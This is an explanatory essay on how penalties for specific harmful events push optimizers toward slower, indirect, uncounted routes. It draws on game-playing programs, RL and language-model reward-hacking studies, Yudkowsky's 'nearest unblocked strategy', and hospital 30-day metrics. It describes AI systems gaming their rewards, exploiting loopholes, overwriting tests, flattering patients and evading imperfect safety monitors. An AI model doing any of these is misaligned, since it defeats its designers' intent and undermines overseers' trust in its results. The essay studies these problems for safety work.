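# Why penalizing specific harmful events pushes optimizers toward slow indirect routes

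## What an event penalty counts and what it leaves out

Designers often steer an automatic system with a score. The system gains points for what its designers want and loses points for what they want to prevent, such as a crash, a shutdown or a death. An event penalty is a fixed deduction that applies each time a listed harmful event counts as having happened. An optimizer is any system that searches among possible plans and picks the one that scores highest, and the objective is the rule that gives each plan its score. An event penalty lowers a plan's score only when an event counts, so a plan that does the same damage in a form that doesn't count loses no points for it. Such plans tend to be slower, more scattered or more roundabout than the obvious one.

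### Two game-playing programs

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays Nintendo games with no knowledge of their rules. The paper appeared on April 1 in a joke venue, but the program is real. One part examined the console's 2,048 bytes of memory over a recording of Murphy playing and picked out the locations whose values tended to rise, such as those holding the score, the level number, and the position on the screen. Another part then searched for button presses that would push those values higher, trying out possible futures in an emulator before committing to the next ten frames.

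The program played Tetris very badly and never completed a line. It stacked pieces as fast as it could, probably because placing a piece earns a few points. Just before the piece that would have ended the game, it pressed pause and left the game paused.

Murphy had not told the program to avoid losing. The objective contained only numbers that go up. In Bubble Bobble, Murphy suspected that a paused screen counted as modest progress because the music counter kept advancing, and something similar probably happened in Tetris, where the program avoided defeat without playing well. In Super Mario Bros., by contrast, the program made Mario jump into an easily avoided pit near the start of a level. Murphy guessed that lives were not part of the objective, so dying did little more than send Mario back one screen.

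The other program is a reinforcement learning agent, which learns by trial and error from a reward signal. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) trained such agents on Road Runner, an Atari game in which a bird collects seed while a coyote chases it. Researchers already knew that agents learn to die on purpose in this game. An agent that dies at the right moment on level 1 gets to repeat part of the level, where it earns more than on level 2, which takes a long time to master. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public catalogue of such cases, describes the death as a way to avoid losing on level 2. The original paper does not support that reading, because the agent died to collect more points, not to avoid a penalty.

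Saunders and colleagues then tried a penalty. They made the deduction for a death on level 1 of Road Runner larger than any reward the agent could otherwise get in an episode, so a death could never produce a net gain. They ran similar tests on Pong and Space Invaders, where other events counted as catastrophes. The penalized agents caused far fewer catastrophes than the ten thousand or more that an agent with no oversight caused in each game, but the rate did not appear to be approaching zero in any of the three. In Pong, this was because the agent forgot how bad the forbidden move was. Its estimate of the move's value drifted until it tried the move again and relearned the penalty. When a human overseer, and later a classifier trained on the overseer's decisions, blocked the moves outright, there were no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders. Some still occurred in Road Runner, where the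 agent could die in more varied ways.

A better learner would forget less, but the Tetris pause is not a weakness of the learner. It is an example of specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behavior that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designer intended. In one of their cases, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, but the arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues argue that careful wording matters more as algorithms become more capable, because a better algorithm may find an intricate solution to a slightly wrong objective that a poorer one would miss. Specification gaming by a system trained on a reward signal is also called reward hacking. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner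 (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found that every frontier language model they tested gamed its instructions at least some of the time in most of eight settings.

Unlike the two games, one entry in the catalogue is a clean example of a system evading an explicit penalty, though it is only an anecdote from social media. A hobbyist connected a neural network to a robot vacuum cleaner, rewarded speed and penalized hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. The penalty counted sensor presses rather than the harm itself, which was bumping into things.

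### The chemical plant

The counting rule is the test that decides whether an occurrence counts as a penalized event. For the vacuum cleaner, it was "a bumper sensor fires". Imperial College London's *exhibition road festival poster* gives a very simple event penalty, in which a Pac-Man player's safe score is its reward minus a safety cost that comes from ghost hits.

A larger example makes the gaps easier to see. Suppose a software controller runs a chemical plant. It earns points for output and loses a fixed number of points for each worker death recorded on site. In symbols,

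score = output − p × N,

where p is the penalty and N is the number of deaths that pass the counting rule. Running the plant dangerously hot raises output and causes accidents, and those deaths go into N. The plant can also raise output by exposing its workers to low levels of a toxic solvent, which kills some of them years later, after they have left. Call these deaths U, for uncounted. The total harm is N + U, but U appears nowhere in the score.

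Heat and solvent are two routes to the same output. A route is the chain of causes by which a plan reaches its result, and it is indirect when it has more steps, delay or intermediaries than the obvious one. The controller can arrive at the solvent route just by comparing scores, without malice or any interest in concealment.

### The four edges of a counting rule

Any rule for counting harms has to specify when a harm must occur, how large it must be, who must have caused it, and what kind of event it must be. Harm that falls outside any of these limits is not penalized.

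An event penalty leaves out harm that comes too late. Every rule has a counting window, the period after an act within which its harm still counts, and the plant's window closes when a worker leaves. Real windows can be short. Under the US regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal rulebook, an employer must report a work-related death to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) only if it occurs within thirty days of the incident. For COVID-19, OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* define the incident as the exposure to the virus at work, so an employer had no duty to report the death of a worker who caught the disease on the job and died forty days later. Murphy ran into the same problem with a search that played a video game. It looked ahead a limited number of frames, and Murphy noted that it had to look past the interval between Mario's death and his reappearance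 to avoid death properly.

An event penalty usually leaves out harms below some minimum size. If the plant's rule covered injuries as well as deaths, someone would have to decide whether a headache counts. If it didn't, a controller could give a thousand workers headaches without penalty. Harm can also fall below the minimum when it is split into small pieces or spread over many people. A penalty can miss very large harms too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) describes a case from 1997, in which the researcher Feldt used simulated evolution to design brakes for aircraft landing on a carrier, with low mechanical stress as part of the score. Evolution almost immediately produced designs with near-perfect scores. They created forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the worst landings were scored as the gentlest.

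A penalty that relies on attribution, the assignment of a harm to the agent whose act caused it, can miss harm done through someone else. The controller might send the hot work to a contractor, whose workers' deaths would appear on another company's register. Penalties often use place as a proxy for attribution, as in "recorded on site". The US reporting rule has a similar exemption based on place. An employer need not report a death on a commercial or public transport system, such as a bus or a train, although the employer may still have to enter it in its own injury records.

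The last limit is on the kind of event counted. The vacuum cleaner got around this limit when it swapped a collision that pressed a sensor for one that did not. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) sets a similar limit in its Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries. The census leaves out fatal illnesses unless an acute exposure caused them, and one reason the bureau gives is the long latency between exposure and illness. But BLS sets no time limit for deaths from injury, and it counts each death in the year it happens, however long ago the injury was.

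The reporting rule and the census thus exclude different deaths. If a worker falls from a ladder and dies six months later, the census counts the death but the thirty-day rule does not. Neither counts a worker who dies of solvent exposure after ten years, because the death comes too late for the rule and is not the kind the census covers. Lengthening the plant's counting window would not be enough to include the solvent deaths if its rule still said "accident". Both American counts exist for inspection and statistics, and nothing here suggests that employers steer deaths around them. But they show that limits like those in the plant example are ordinary, and that officials can have sensible reasons for setting them, such as the difficulty of tracing a death to a workplace ten years later.

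### Deterrence and displacement

Suppose the plant's owners introduce the penalty and the register goes from four deaths a year to none. That could mean two very different things. Under deterrence the harm stops. Under displacement it moves to where the rule does not count it. With invented numbers for the deaths that one year of operation eventually causes:

| | Deaths on the register (N) | Later deaths from exposure (U) | Total |
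|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Penalty; the plant runs cooler and makes less | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty; the plant runs cooler and uses more solvent | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The owners see the same register in both penalty cases. A useful measure is the rise in uncounted harm divided by the fall in counted harm. This ratio is 0 for the plant that makes less and 1 for the plant that uses more solvent. If it is above 1, the penalty has increased total harm. Most real cases presumably lie between 0 and 1, but nobody can calculate the ratio from the register alone, because the register omits the uncounted deaths.

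An experiment can show what a count leaves out, because whoever builds the simulated world can see everything in it. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a grid of 25 cells with four piles of dirt and a bin. A simulated robot can carry dirt to the bin or cover it with a rug, and a sensor reports only how many cells look clean. Osei first wrote two policies by hand and ran each on 20 layouts. Their sensor scores were nearly the same. The policy that covered all the dirt averaged 24.0 and binned none, while the policy that used the bin averaged 23.9 and binned an average of 3.6 piles.

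An agent trained on the sensor reading alone covered two piles and delivered none. Osei then charged the agent two points for each pile it covered and two more if it ended an episode still holding dirt it had picked up, against the one point that a clean-looking cell earns. These are the only ways in this world to make a cell look clean without cleaning it, so an exact identity holds over every episode:

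gain in clean-looking cells = piles delivered + penalized events.

The penalty therefore counts exactly the gap between what the sensor reports and what the designer wants. If a designer also capped the penalized events at K, deliveries could fall short of the sensor's gain by at most K. Penalizing only covering would have left the other route unpenalized, but the robot could have used that route for only one pile, because it can hold no more than one.

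After retraining, the agent covered nothing and delivered two of the four piles. This is deterrence, with some reservations. Osei still counted one penalized event in the final run, which must have been a pile picked up and never delivered, and the result comes from a single layout. The penalty made cheating unprofitable but did not by itself teach the agent to clean. Half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning, and in an earlier version, where newer data overwrote the demonstrations, deliveries fell back toward the unpenalized level.

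Osei could list every event to penalize because the grid has six actions and only two ways to cheat. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) explains why such complete lists are rare by splitting a reward into a part about the task and a part about how the system should treat its surroundings in general. Designers find the task part fairly easy to specify because they have been thinking about the task. The other part has to cover everything outside the task that could go wrong, and nobody can list all of that for a chemical plant.

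## Why the best plan moves to an uncounted route

The owners of the chemical plant can't list every harm, but they can set a very large penalty for the ones they do list. A larger penalty helps only up to a point, and a short calculation shows where that point is.

### The threshold

Give each plan the score

J = U − λN,

where U is the value of the work the plan gets done, N is the expected number of counted events, and λ is the penalty for each event. (U stood for uncounted deaths in the earlier plant example. From here on it means task value.) Because N is an average, a plan with one chance in a hundred of causing a counted death has N = 0.01.

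Let U₀ be the highest task value among the plans with N = 0. A plan with counted events beats the best of those only if U − λN is greater than U₀, which rearranges to

λ < (U − U₀) / N.

The right-hand side is the extra value the plan gains per counted event. The threshold is the largest value of this ratio among all the plans with counted events. Once λ exceeds it, all of those plans score below the uncounted plan worth U₀, so the optimizer picks the uncounted plan. That plan's score doesn't contain λ, so raising λ further doesn't change the choice.

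Suppose running the plant hot is worth 100 and causes one counted death. Slow exposure to the solvent is worth 90 and running safely is worth 40, and neither causes a counted death.

| Penalty λ | Score for running hot | Score for slow exposure | Score for running safely | Controller's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 90 | 40 | Running hot |
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 40 | Running hot |
| 20 | 80 | 90 | 40 | Slow exposure |
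| 1,000 | −900 | 90 | 40 | Slow exposure |

The threshold is (100 − 90) / 1 = 10. If the penalty λ is above 10, the optimizer chooses slow exposure. It never chooses safe running, because slow exposure scores 90 and safe running scores 40 regardless of λ. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a language model, where a penalized form of cheating vanished and an unpenalized form rose to about 26% of attempts, whatever the size of the penalty.

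The threshold is known from work on exact penalties, which *An Exact Penalization Viewpoint of Constrained Optimization* (Burke, 1991) traces to papers by Eremin and Zangwill in the 1960s. This method replaces a constraint with a penalty for breaking it, and above some finite penalty the new problem can have the same solution as the original. The plant's penalty fully enforces the constraint N = 0 in this way, but N = 0 is the wrong constraint.

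A finite threshold doesn't always exist. Burke shows that, at least when comparing a solution with others near it, one exists exactly when the problem is "calm", which roughly means that loosening the constraint slightly can improve the result at most in proportion. With three plans, a threshold does exist. But suppose a controller could choose any level of counted risk, and a risk of N brought 10√N in extra value. Near zero, a small increase in risk would add a disproportionately large amount of value, so the best choice at a penalty of λ would be N = 25/λ², or 0.25 at a penalty of 10 and 0.0025 at a penalty of 100. As the penalty rose, counted harm would shrink without reaching zero, and the controller would still approach the best uncounted plan, whether or not that plan was harmful.

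### When the harmful route carries a small counted risk

Slow exposure might still cause a death that is counted. Suppose the solvent has a one in a hundred chance of killing a worker on site, so that N = 0.01. Running safely is then the only plan with N = 0, and U₀ falls to 40. The ratio is (100 − 40) / 1 = 60 for running hot and (90 − 40) / 0.01 = 5,000 for slow exposure. The controller exposes workers at any penalty between about 10 and 5,000, and runs the plant safely only above 5,000.

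So an enormous penalty can work if a little of the harm from the harmful route is counted. But it also rules out useful plans that carry a small risk of an accident. Suppose the controller could have the ventilation repaired, which would be worth 60 but carry a 1 in 200 chance of a fatal fall. At a penalty of 5,000, the repair scores 60 − 25 = 35, which is less than safe running scores without it, so the controller leaves the ventilation broken. At that penalty, a plan worth 20 points more than safe running would need a risk below 1 in 250 to be chosen.

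The same calculation applies when the monitor is unreliable. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a mission and loses some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. If the monitor catches a share q of violations, a plan with one violation has N = q, and the penalty has to exceed (U − U₀) / q. If the monitor catches one violation in ten, the penalty must be more than ten times the gain from cheating. If it catches one in a hundred, the penalty must be more than a hundred times the gain. Baum argues that more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor. In that case q falls during training, and a penalty that was once large enough becomes too small.

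### Nearest unblocked strategy

Optimizers discover new plans, but the calculation so far assumes a fixed set. If the controller had found only two plans, running hot and running safely, any penalty above 60 would make it run safely. The owners would reasonably conclude that the penalty worked, but it would stop working once the controller found the solvent plan.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI alignment researcher, described this pattern in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital. The term means the plan most like a forbidden one that does not trigger the prohibition. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. With more computing power it considers more options, including giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and deduct 100 points for any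 event in which the AI administers heroin, so it chooses cocaine instead. When they penalize the other prohibited drugs, it plans to research a new drug that isn't on the list.

Eventually the programmers define a category that covers the AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people. The AI then plans to build a separate machine to administer heroin, and when they penalize that, it plans to pay humans to administer it. They penalize drugging people against their will, whoever does it, and the AI plans an advertising campaign to persuade people to take heroin voluntarily. They penalize that too, and the AI goes back to taking out the garbage. Later it becomes too capable for the programmers to edit, and it notices that it could alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates.

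In Yudkowsky's notation, X_i is the AI's best plan on round i. People find it undesirable and add a penalty P_i to exclude it. The AI then settles on something acceptable until its options expand. Its new best plan, X_(i+1), is roughly X_i with the smallest change that avoids P_i. The size of the deduction makes no difference, because each replacement has N = 0 under the rules in force at the time.

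### Testing the preconditions

Yudkowsky expects this pattern only when three conditions hold. First, the system searches for plans by their consequences, or runs some other search in which the reason for choosing a blocked plan also favors similar plans. Second, the domain is rich, meaning that nobody can be sure they have described all the relevant similar plans. Third, the designers have no complete statement of what they value.

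The problem mostly disappears without search. A plant that follows a fixed timetable cannot find the solvent route when someone deletes the hot setting from it. But even a poor search can cause the problem. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some odd reason. Forbidding that move might lead the program to move the queen to the left edge for the same reason.

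Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted in a comment on the entry that anyone would build a system to maximize something subject to ad hoc penalties, because the design "looks totally doomed". He thought that if nobody can define a goal explicitly, people should build a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition. Yudkowsky guessed that they disagreed about whether advanced systems would end up maximizing something over a rich domain anyway. Christiano seems to have been too optimistic about what people would build, since Baum describes rewards combined with penalties for detected violations as similar to modern training for AI agents. But in such training, the training process itself does at least part of the search, and the resulting model doesn't necessarily choose actions by predicting their consequences.

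Richness is a matter of degree. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who penalizes the center square can check the other eight and confirm that none is strategically almost the same. Osei's cleaning robot was similarly simple, with only two ways to cheat. A more complicated game can already be too rich for such a check. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's post *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* recalls Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep some of its tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders and swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organizers slowed such swaps from 1982, but by Lenat's account the rule changes created more loopholes than they removed. In one new loophole, a damaged ship sank itself so that it wouldn't reduce the fleet's agility.

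*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) compared richer and poorer domains more directly. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems, 32 of them from real regulations with the later amendments removed, and trained a language model to write high-scoring plans. Whenever a plan exploited a loophole, they added a written rule against it, and any later plan that broke an added rule received no reward. In the invented systems, discoveries leveled off once the model had found the planted loopholes. In the systems based on real regulations, the model kept adapting. Five of these were run for 100 rounds, and in most of them the model kept finding loopholes long after its best scores had peaked. Many later plans used the old mechanism but sounded more compliant. The researchers also multiplied the negative terms in the scoring by factors from 0 to 20.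 Larger penalties delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many of the historical loopholes the model found. Another language model simulated the consequences of each plan, so the results are evidence about the mechanism but little evidence about how often real institutions would be harmed.

Chess shows why a complete statement of value matters. The game is too complicated for people to identify every winning move, but a program can recognize checkmate exactly, so its designers don't have to keep correcting how it evaluates positions. Likewise, the plant's owners wouldn't have to keep correcting their penalty if they could apply it to every death the plant caused, whenever and wherever it happened. If slow exposure eventually killed one worker, that plan would score 90 − λ, and any penalty above 60 would make safe running the better choice. When only one such death in a hundred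 counted, the penalty had to be 5,000.

### Why the replacement is often slow

The replacement plan is often slow because the penalty removes the quick and direct ways of reaching a result first, not because J rewards delay. People usually write counting rules for harms they have seen or can easily picture, and those harms tend to follow soon after an act, in one place, with an obvious cause. The optimizer then takes the best plan that still reaches the result, and many of the plans left are slow, scattered or run through intermediaries.

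If a fast uncounted plan is available, the optimizer has no reason to avoid it. Cocaine is as direct as heroin, and so is altering someone's brain. The robot vacuum cleaner drove backwards without any delay. In Yudkowsky's story, the indirect plans, such as the paid helpers and the advertising campaign, appear only after the programmers have blocked more direct ones.

Taking the detour instead of the forbidden plan loses some task value, c, which is 10 in the plant. The optimizer takes the detour only if c is smaller than both the penalty it avoids and the loss from switching to the best harmless plan, which is 60 here. If slow exposure reduced the plant's output by 70 points, the controller would run safely under any penalty above 60. The owners could get the same result by increasing the value of safe running. If it were worth 95, the controller would not choose slow exposure at any penalty,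 and a penalty just above 5 would be enough to stop it from running the plant hot.

Long routes can also fail. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds only about 35% of the time. A route worth 100 if every step works and nothing otherwise is then worth about 35 on average, which is less than safe running. Delay reduces the route's value further if the optimizer discounts, meaning that it gives less weight to value that arrives later.

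A limited search also makes elaborate detours less likely. A search that starts from the forbidden plan and makes small changes will find close substitutes first, which is presumably why cocaine comes before the advertising campaign. The threshold calculation implies only that the optimizer picks the most valuable uncounted plan it knows of, not that this plan will resemble the forbidden one. Close neighbors of a good plan often share whatever made it good, but an optimizer that searches widely enough could pick something that looks nothing like the original.

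More capable systems should therefore find more of these routes, and at first they seemed to. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 44 versions of AI models and reports that, before July 2026, cheating was more common among later versions. The newest GPT, Gemini and Kimi models of that period cheated in 95% to 100% of episodes. From July on, several model families cheated less. The researchers chose July as the turning point only after seeing the data, so it needs testing on later models. But the decline suggests that models can get better at finding loopholes without using them more.

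### Learning the general rule from patches

If people can't list every bad plan, Armstrong proposed, a system might be able to infer the rest. In Armstrong's example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase. Its owners add a patch, "don't break any white vases", and the robot breaks a blue one. They add patches for blue, red, and mauve-turquoise vases, and so on. Armstrong suggested that the robot should treat these patches as examples and learn what they have in common, which is that it shouldn't break vases. Even the patch about white vases takes some learning, because the robot has to recognize a white vase in any place and any light.

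Armstrong hoped the method would extend much further. From patches such as "don't vacuum the cat", "don't use bleach on paintings" and "don't obey human orders when the human is drunk", a system might infer that it shouldn't imprison small children. Armstrong left open whether any set of patches could be rich enough for this, and whether the system might learn to manipulate people instead.

Yudkowsky's entry contains an argument against the idea. "Poisonous" is a single word, but the set of molecules it covers is extremely complicated, and people find the concept simple only because they already have it. Yudkowsky thinks the same is true of "low-value", so a set of examples people put together would probably miss many of the ways a plan can be bad. The vase patches are easy to generalize because they differ only in color, but nothing in them bears on children.

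One commenter on Armstrong's post was more hopeful, because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones, and "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colors. Another replied that this helps only when the rule people want is the simpler one. If people deliver rewards by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button being pressed" may be the simplest explanation, and it is the one they least want a system to learn. A third commenter thought the patches were unrealistic. A child scolded for breaking a white vase doesn't conclude that breaking blue ones is allowed, and people who patch real systems usually know enough to write a more general rule.

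Armstrong later commented under the post that it was old and no longer really reflected Armstrong's views. By 2022 Armstrong was working on concept extrapolation, the subject of the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022). It aims to extend a concept sensibly to different situations, as physicists did with mass when they learned about special relativity. This seems closer to the real difficulty, since the bad plans that matter most are unlike any example.

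Recent experiments give mixed results on whether training against known bad behavior also prevents new forms of it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes language models trained for clinical counseling and creative writing. The researchers retrained the reward model, the system that scores responses, on the bad behaviors they had discovered, but this did not prevent reward hacking. The reward model's accuracy on test data rose only from 78.48% to 78.61%. Discovering and updating penalties throughout training worked better, though this method can respond only to behavior that has already appeared. Ward and colleagues had more success in six toy tasks. They confined what the model learned from flagged cheating to a removable part of the network, and removing that part also suppressed forms of cheating that nobody had flagged. In one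 of the tasks, though, the flagged and unflagged forms were just different filler words, such as "actually" and "indeed", which are closer to variants of one behavior than to different kinds of behavior.

### When an event penalty does deter

A penalty deters harm when it exceeds the threshold and the best plan with N = 0 is one the designers would accept. The counting rule therefore only has to cover the harmful plans that would otherwise score higher than the best harmless one. The optimizer also has to be able to find that harmless plan.

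Training a model to write code can meet these conditions. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a reward of R − λψ, where R is 1 if the code passes the visible tests and 0 if it doesn't, and ψ is a monitor's score for cheating, between 0 and 1. At λ = 10, cheating to pass the tests earns no net reward once ψ reaches 0.1. Without the penalty, 82% to 91% of passing solutions were cheats, and 5% to 8% of attempts passed honestly. With λ = 10 and the best monitor, cheats fell to 1.5% of passes and honest passes rose to 30.8% of attempts, so the model had learned to solve more problems as well as to cheat less. A penalty that counted only seven literal features left cheating at 10.5%, while a broader version held it to 1.2%.

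It also helps if the designers know the loophole in advance. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes two environments with known loopholes, one where a model could overwrite the tests for its code and one that partly rewarded it for flattering medical patients. The researchers tried penalties for detected cheating alongside other methods, and the best interventions did about as well as training with no loophole.

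Designers who control the environment can sometimes remove a route instead of penalizing it. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), limiting AI agents' access to files, the evaluation itself, and other parts of the environment cut the rate of exploits from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents still completed about 83% of their tasks. Removing a route requires no choice of λ, so it avoids the side effect of the 5,000-point penalty, which also stopped the ventilation repair. But designers can remove only the routes they know about, so Yudkowsky preferred to give a system a list of permitted strategies rather than a growing list of forbidden ones.

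## Harm that arrives after the counting stops

The plant's register left out the solvent deaths because they happened after the workers had left. Delay can also reduce a penalty gradually. Suppose the optimizer loses λ × w points for each harm, where w is a weight between 0 and 1 that depends on when the harm happens. Counting windows, training episodes and discounting all make w fall with time, but the optimizer gains from a different kind of delay under each.

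### Windows and episodes

With a counting window, the weight w is 1 until the window closes and 0 after that. Under the thirty-day US reporting rule, a death on day 30 has full weight and a death on day 31 has none, so an optimizer gains by picking a method slow enough that the deaths come after day 30.

A training episode is one run of a task, after which the environment resets and scoring starts again, so harm that occurs after the last step isn't counted. Because the episode ends at a fixed time, the agent can also avoid the penalty by doing the harmful thing late. Say an episode lasts 200 steps and the solvent takes 50 steps to kill. Exposure at step 150 causes a counted death at step 200, while exposure from step 151 onward goes unpenalized because the death comes after the episode ends. A controller that can tell how many steps remain would score best by running safely for 150 steps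 and using the solvent for the last 50.

If the solvent takes 300 steps to kill, no deaths occur in training, so the controller has none to learn from and the size of the penalty doesn't matter. Osei could penalize the cleaning robot for dirt it still held at the end because the dirt was visible in the final state, but solvent damage might not be visible in a worker who still feels well.

### Discounting

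An optimizer that discounts multiplies value by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for each step it lies in the future. A harm t steps away therefore has weight γ^t. If an act brings 10 points now and a penalty of 1,000 points t steps later, its score is

10 − 1,000 × γ^t.

The act gives the optimizer a net gain when γ^t is below 0.01, where t is the number of steps until the harm. This means t must be greater than ln(100) / −ln(γ). For γ = 0.99 this is 458.2, so the harm must be at least 459 steps away. Each tenfold increase in the penalty raises that threshold by only about 229 steps.

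For discounting to make the act worthwhile, the harm has to come at least 459 steps after the benefit. If both arrive 500 steps from now, both shrink by the same factor and the harm still outweighs the benefit. A poisoner who wants an inheritance gets the money only when the victim dies, so a slower poison delays the money as much as the death. The plant, however, sells its output right away, and the deaths come years later.

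Even a plant that counted every solvent death, however late, could have this problem. Slow exposure was worth 90 and safe running 40, so the penalty for one certain death has to exceed 50/γ^t. For a death ten years later, that threshold is about 167 if γ is 0.99 per month, but more than 400 quadrillion if γ is 0.99 per day. Designers often choose γ to make learning faster or more stable, and may not notice that the choice also determines how much a later death matters.

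Discounting also limits how long an optimizer will wait for a reward. A detour that yields a reward of 100 after t steps beats a safe plan that yields 40 now as long as 100 × γ^t is above 40.

| Discount factor | Delay at which 10 points now outweigh a 1,000-point harm | Longest wait for 100 that still beats 40 now |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44 steps | 8 steps |
| 0.99 | 459 steps | 91 steps |
| 0.999 | 4,603 steps | 915 steps |

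Lowering the discount factor γ shortens the detours an optimizer will take to reach its goal, but it also shortens the period over which harm carries much weight. Raising γ lengthens both, so no value of γ fixes both problems.

### Deaths around day 30

Surgery is a good place to look for this kind of delay because regulators and professional bodies grade it by 30-day survival. If staff prolong intensive treatment of dying patients until day 30 has passed, deaths should jump just afterward.

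Maxwell, Wong and colleagues (2014) used 595,089 US hospital records of major heart surgery from 2005 to 2009 to estimate the risk of death in the hospital for each day after surgery. They looked for a jump in that risk with a statistical method that finds where a trend changes, and found changes at day 6 and day 30. The first occurs because most patients who recover normally have gone home by then, but the researchers had no medical explanation for the second. According to Medical Xpress' *Spike in postoperative cardiac surgery deaths* (2014), a patient still alive in the hospital on day 30 had about a 1% chance of dying by the next day, compared with 0.63% to 0.81% on each day of the week before.

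This is consistent with doctors and families putting off ending treatment, but it is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the second change ran from day 20 to day 35, so the trend may have changed well before the benchmark. The study also had no data on when anyone decided to withdraw treatment. If Maxwell's suspicion is right, the measure mostly delayed deaths that would have happened anyway, and the harm was the extra days of intensive care and discomfort.

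Two later studies found no jump. Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues (2019), in *Using a National Representative Sample to Evaluate the Integrity*, compared death rates on days 26 to 30 with those on days 31 to 35 at 158 US hospitals, using 1.7 million surgical admissions of all kinds. No hospital had a statistically significant increase, but the test seems to have had no chance of finding one. As the paper describes it, the test compared five daily rates with five others at each hospital. Even if all five later rates were higher than all five earlier ones, such a test couldn't give a p-value below about 0.004, and the researchers required 0.00029 because they were testing so many hospitals. They also saw no sharp change in the combined survival curve, though a rise as small as Maxwell's would be hard to see by eye.

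The other study, which Qiu and colleagues summarize, is closer to Maxwell's question. Hua and colleagues examined heart bypass patients in Massachusetts and New York to see whether public reporting of 30-day deaths delayed the withdrawal of life support, and found no increase in deaths just after day 30. Surgeons can also improve their figures by refusing to operate on high-risk patients, whose deaths then don't appear in any surgeon's record. Qiu and colleagues cite evidence that some patients were refused surgery this way after New York published individual surgeons' death rates.

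### Readmissions and observation stays

The Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program penalizes hospitals financially if too many patients return as inpatients within thirty days of leaving. Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, announced the program in 2010 and began charging penalties in October 2012. It first covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

Hospitals could avoid the penalty by delaying readmissions until day 31. The American College of Cardiology's *Trends in Hospital Readmissions and Mortality Rates* (2019) summarizes a study that found no sign of this. Daily readmission rates had fallen across most of the sixty days after discharge, with no jump at day 30, even at hospitals that had paid penalties. The study had a better than 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1%, so such delays can't have been common.

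A hospital can also avoid the penalty by classifying a patient as under "observation". The patient may lie in the same ward and see the same doctors as an inpatient, but the program doesn't count the stay. Wadhera, Joynt Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Hospital revisits within 30 days after discharge for medical conditions*, followed about three million hospital stays from 2012 to 2015. Each month, readmissions fell by 0.023 per 100 discharges, while observation stays rose by 0.022 and emergency visits that ended with the patient sent home rose by 0.023. Uncounted visits thus rose about twice as much as counted ones fell, which would be a displacement ratio of 2 if the program caused both changes and each visit were equally bad. But the study had no comparison group, and a patient whom an emergency department can treat and send home may be better off than one who needs a bed.

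*Accounting for the Growth of Observation Stays* (Sabbatini, Joynt-Maddox and colleagues, 2022) used 8.9 million hospitalizations to compare the three targeted conditions with others that the program did not cover. On the official count, readmissions for the targeted conditions fell by 1.48 percentage points, 0.35 points more than for the others. With observation stays counted, both as first visits and as returns, the fall was only 0.66 points and the advantage over the other conditions disappeared. In a separate comparison, readmissions fell more at hospitals exempt from the program than at hospitals subject to it. So the program may have deterred very few readmissions, and much of its apparent success came from stays that were no longer counted.

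Hospitals did not necessarily move patients into observation stays to escape the penalty. Several of the same researchers tested this in *Medicare's hospital readmissions reduction program and the rise in observation stays* (Wright, Parrish and colleagues, 2023). Observation stays rose for both targeted and untargeted conditions. After the penalties began, they grew only 0.02 percentage points a month faster for targeted conditions, or about half a point over two years. Wright and colleagues consider this difference too small to matter much, although the program's apparent effect on readmissions was only 0.35 points.

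Large-scale evasion is also unlikely for financial reasons. Relabeling an inpatient stay as observation can cut Medicare's payment for it by more than 75%, while the average penalty in 2018 was $217,000, or 0.64% of a hospital's Medicare patient revenue. For most hospitals, relabeling probably cost more than the penalty it avoided. Wright and colleagues think medical advances and Medicare's audits are more likely causes of the shift to observation stays. The auditors were reclaiming payments for short inpatient stays that they thought should have been observation, and in 2013 they identified nearly $3.65 billion in overpayments. If that is right, hospitals were mostly responding to the risk of losing those payments, and the readmission figures improved as a side effect.

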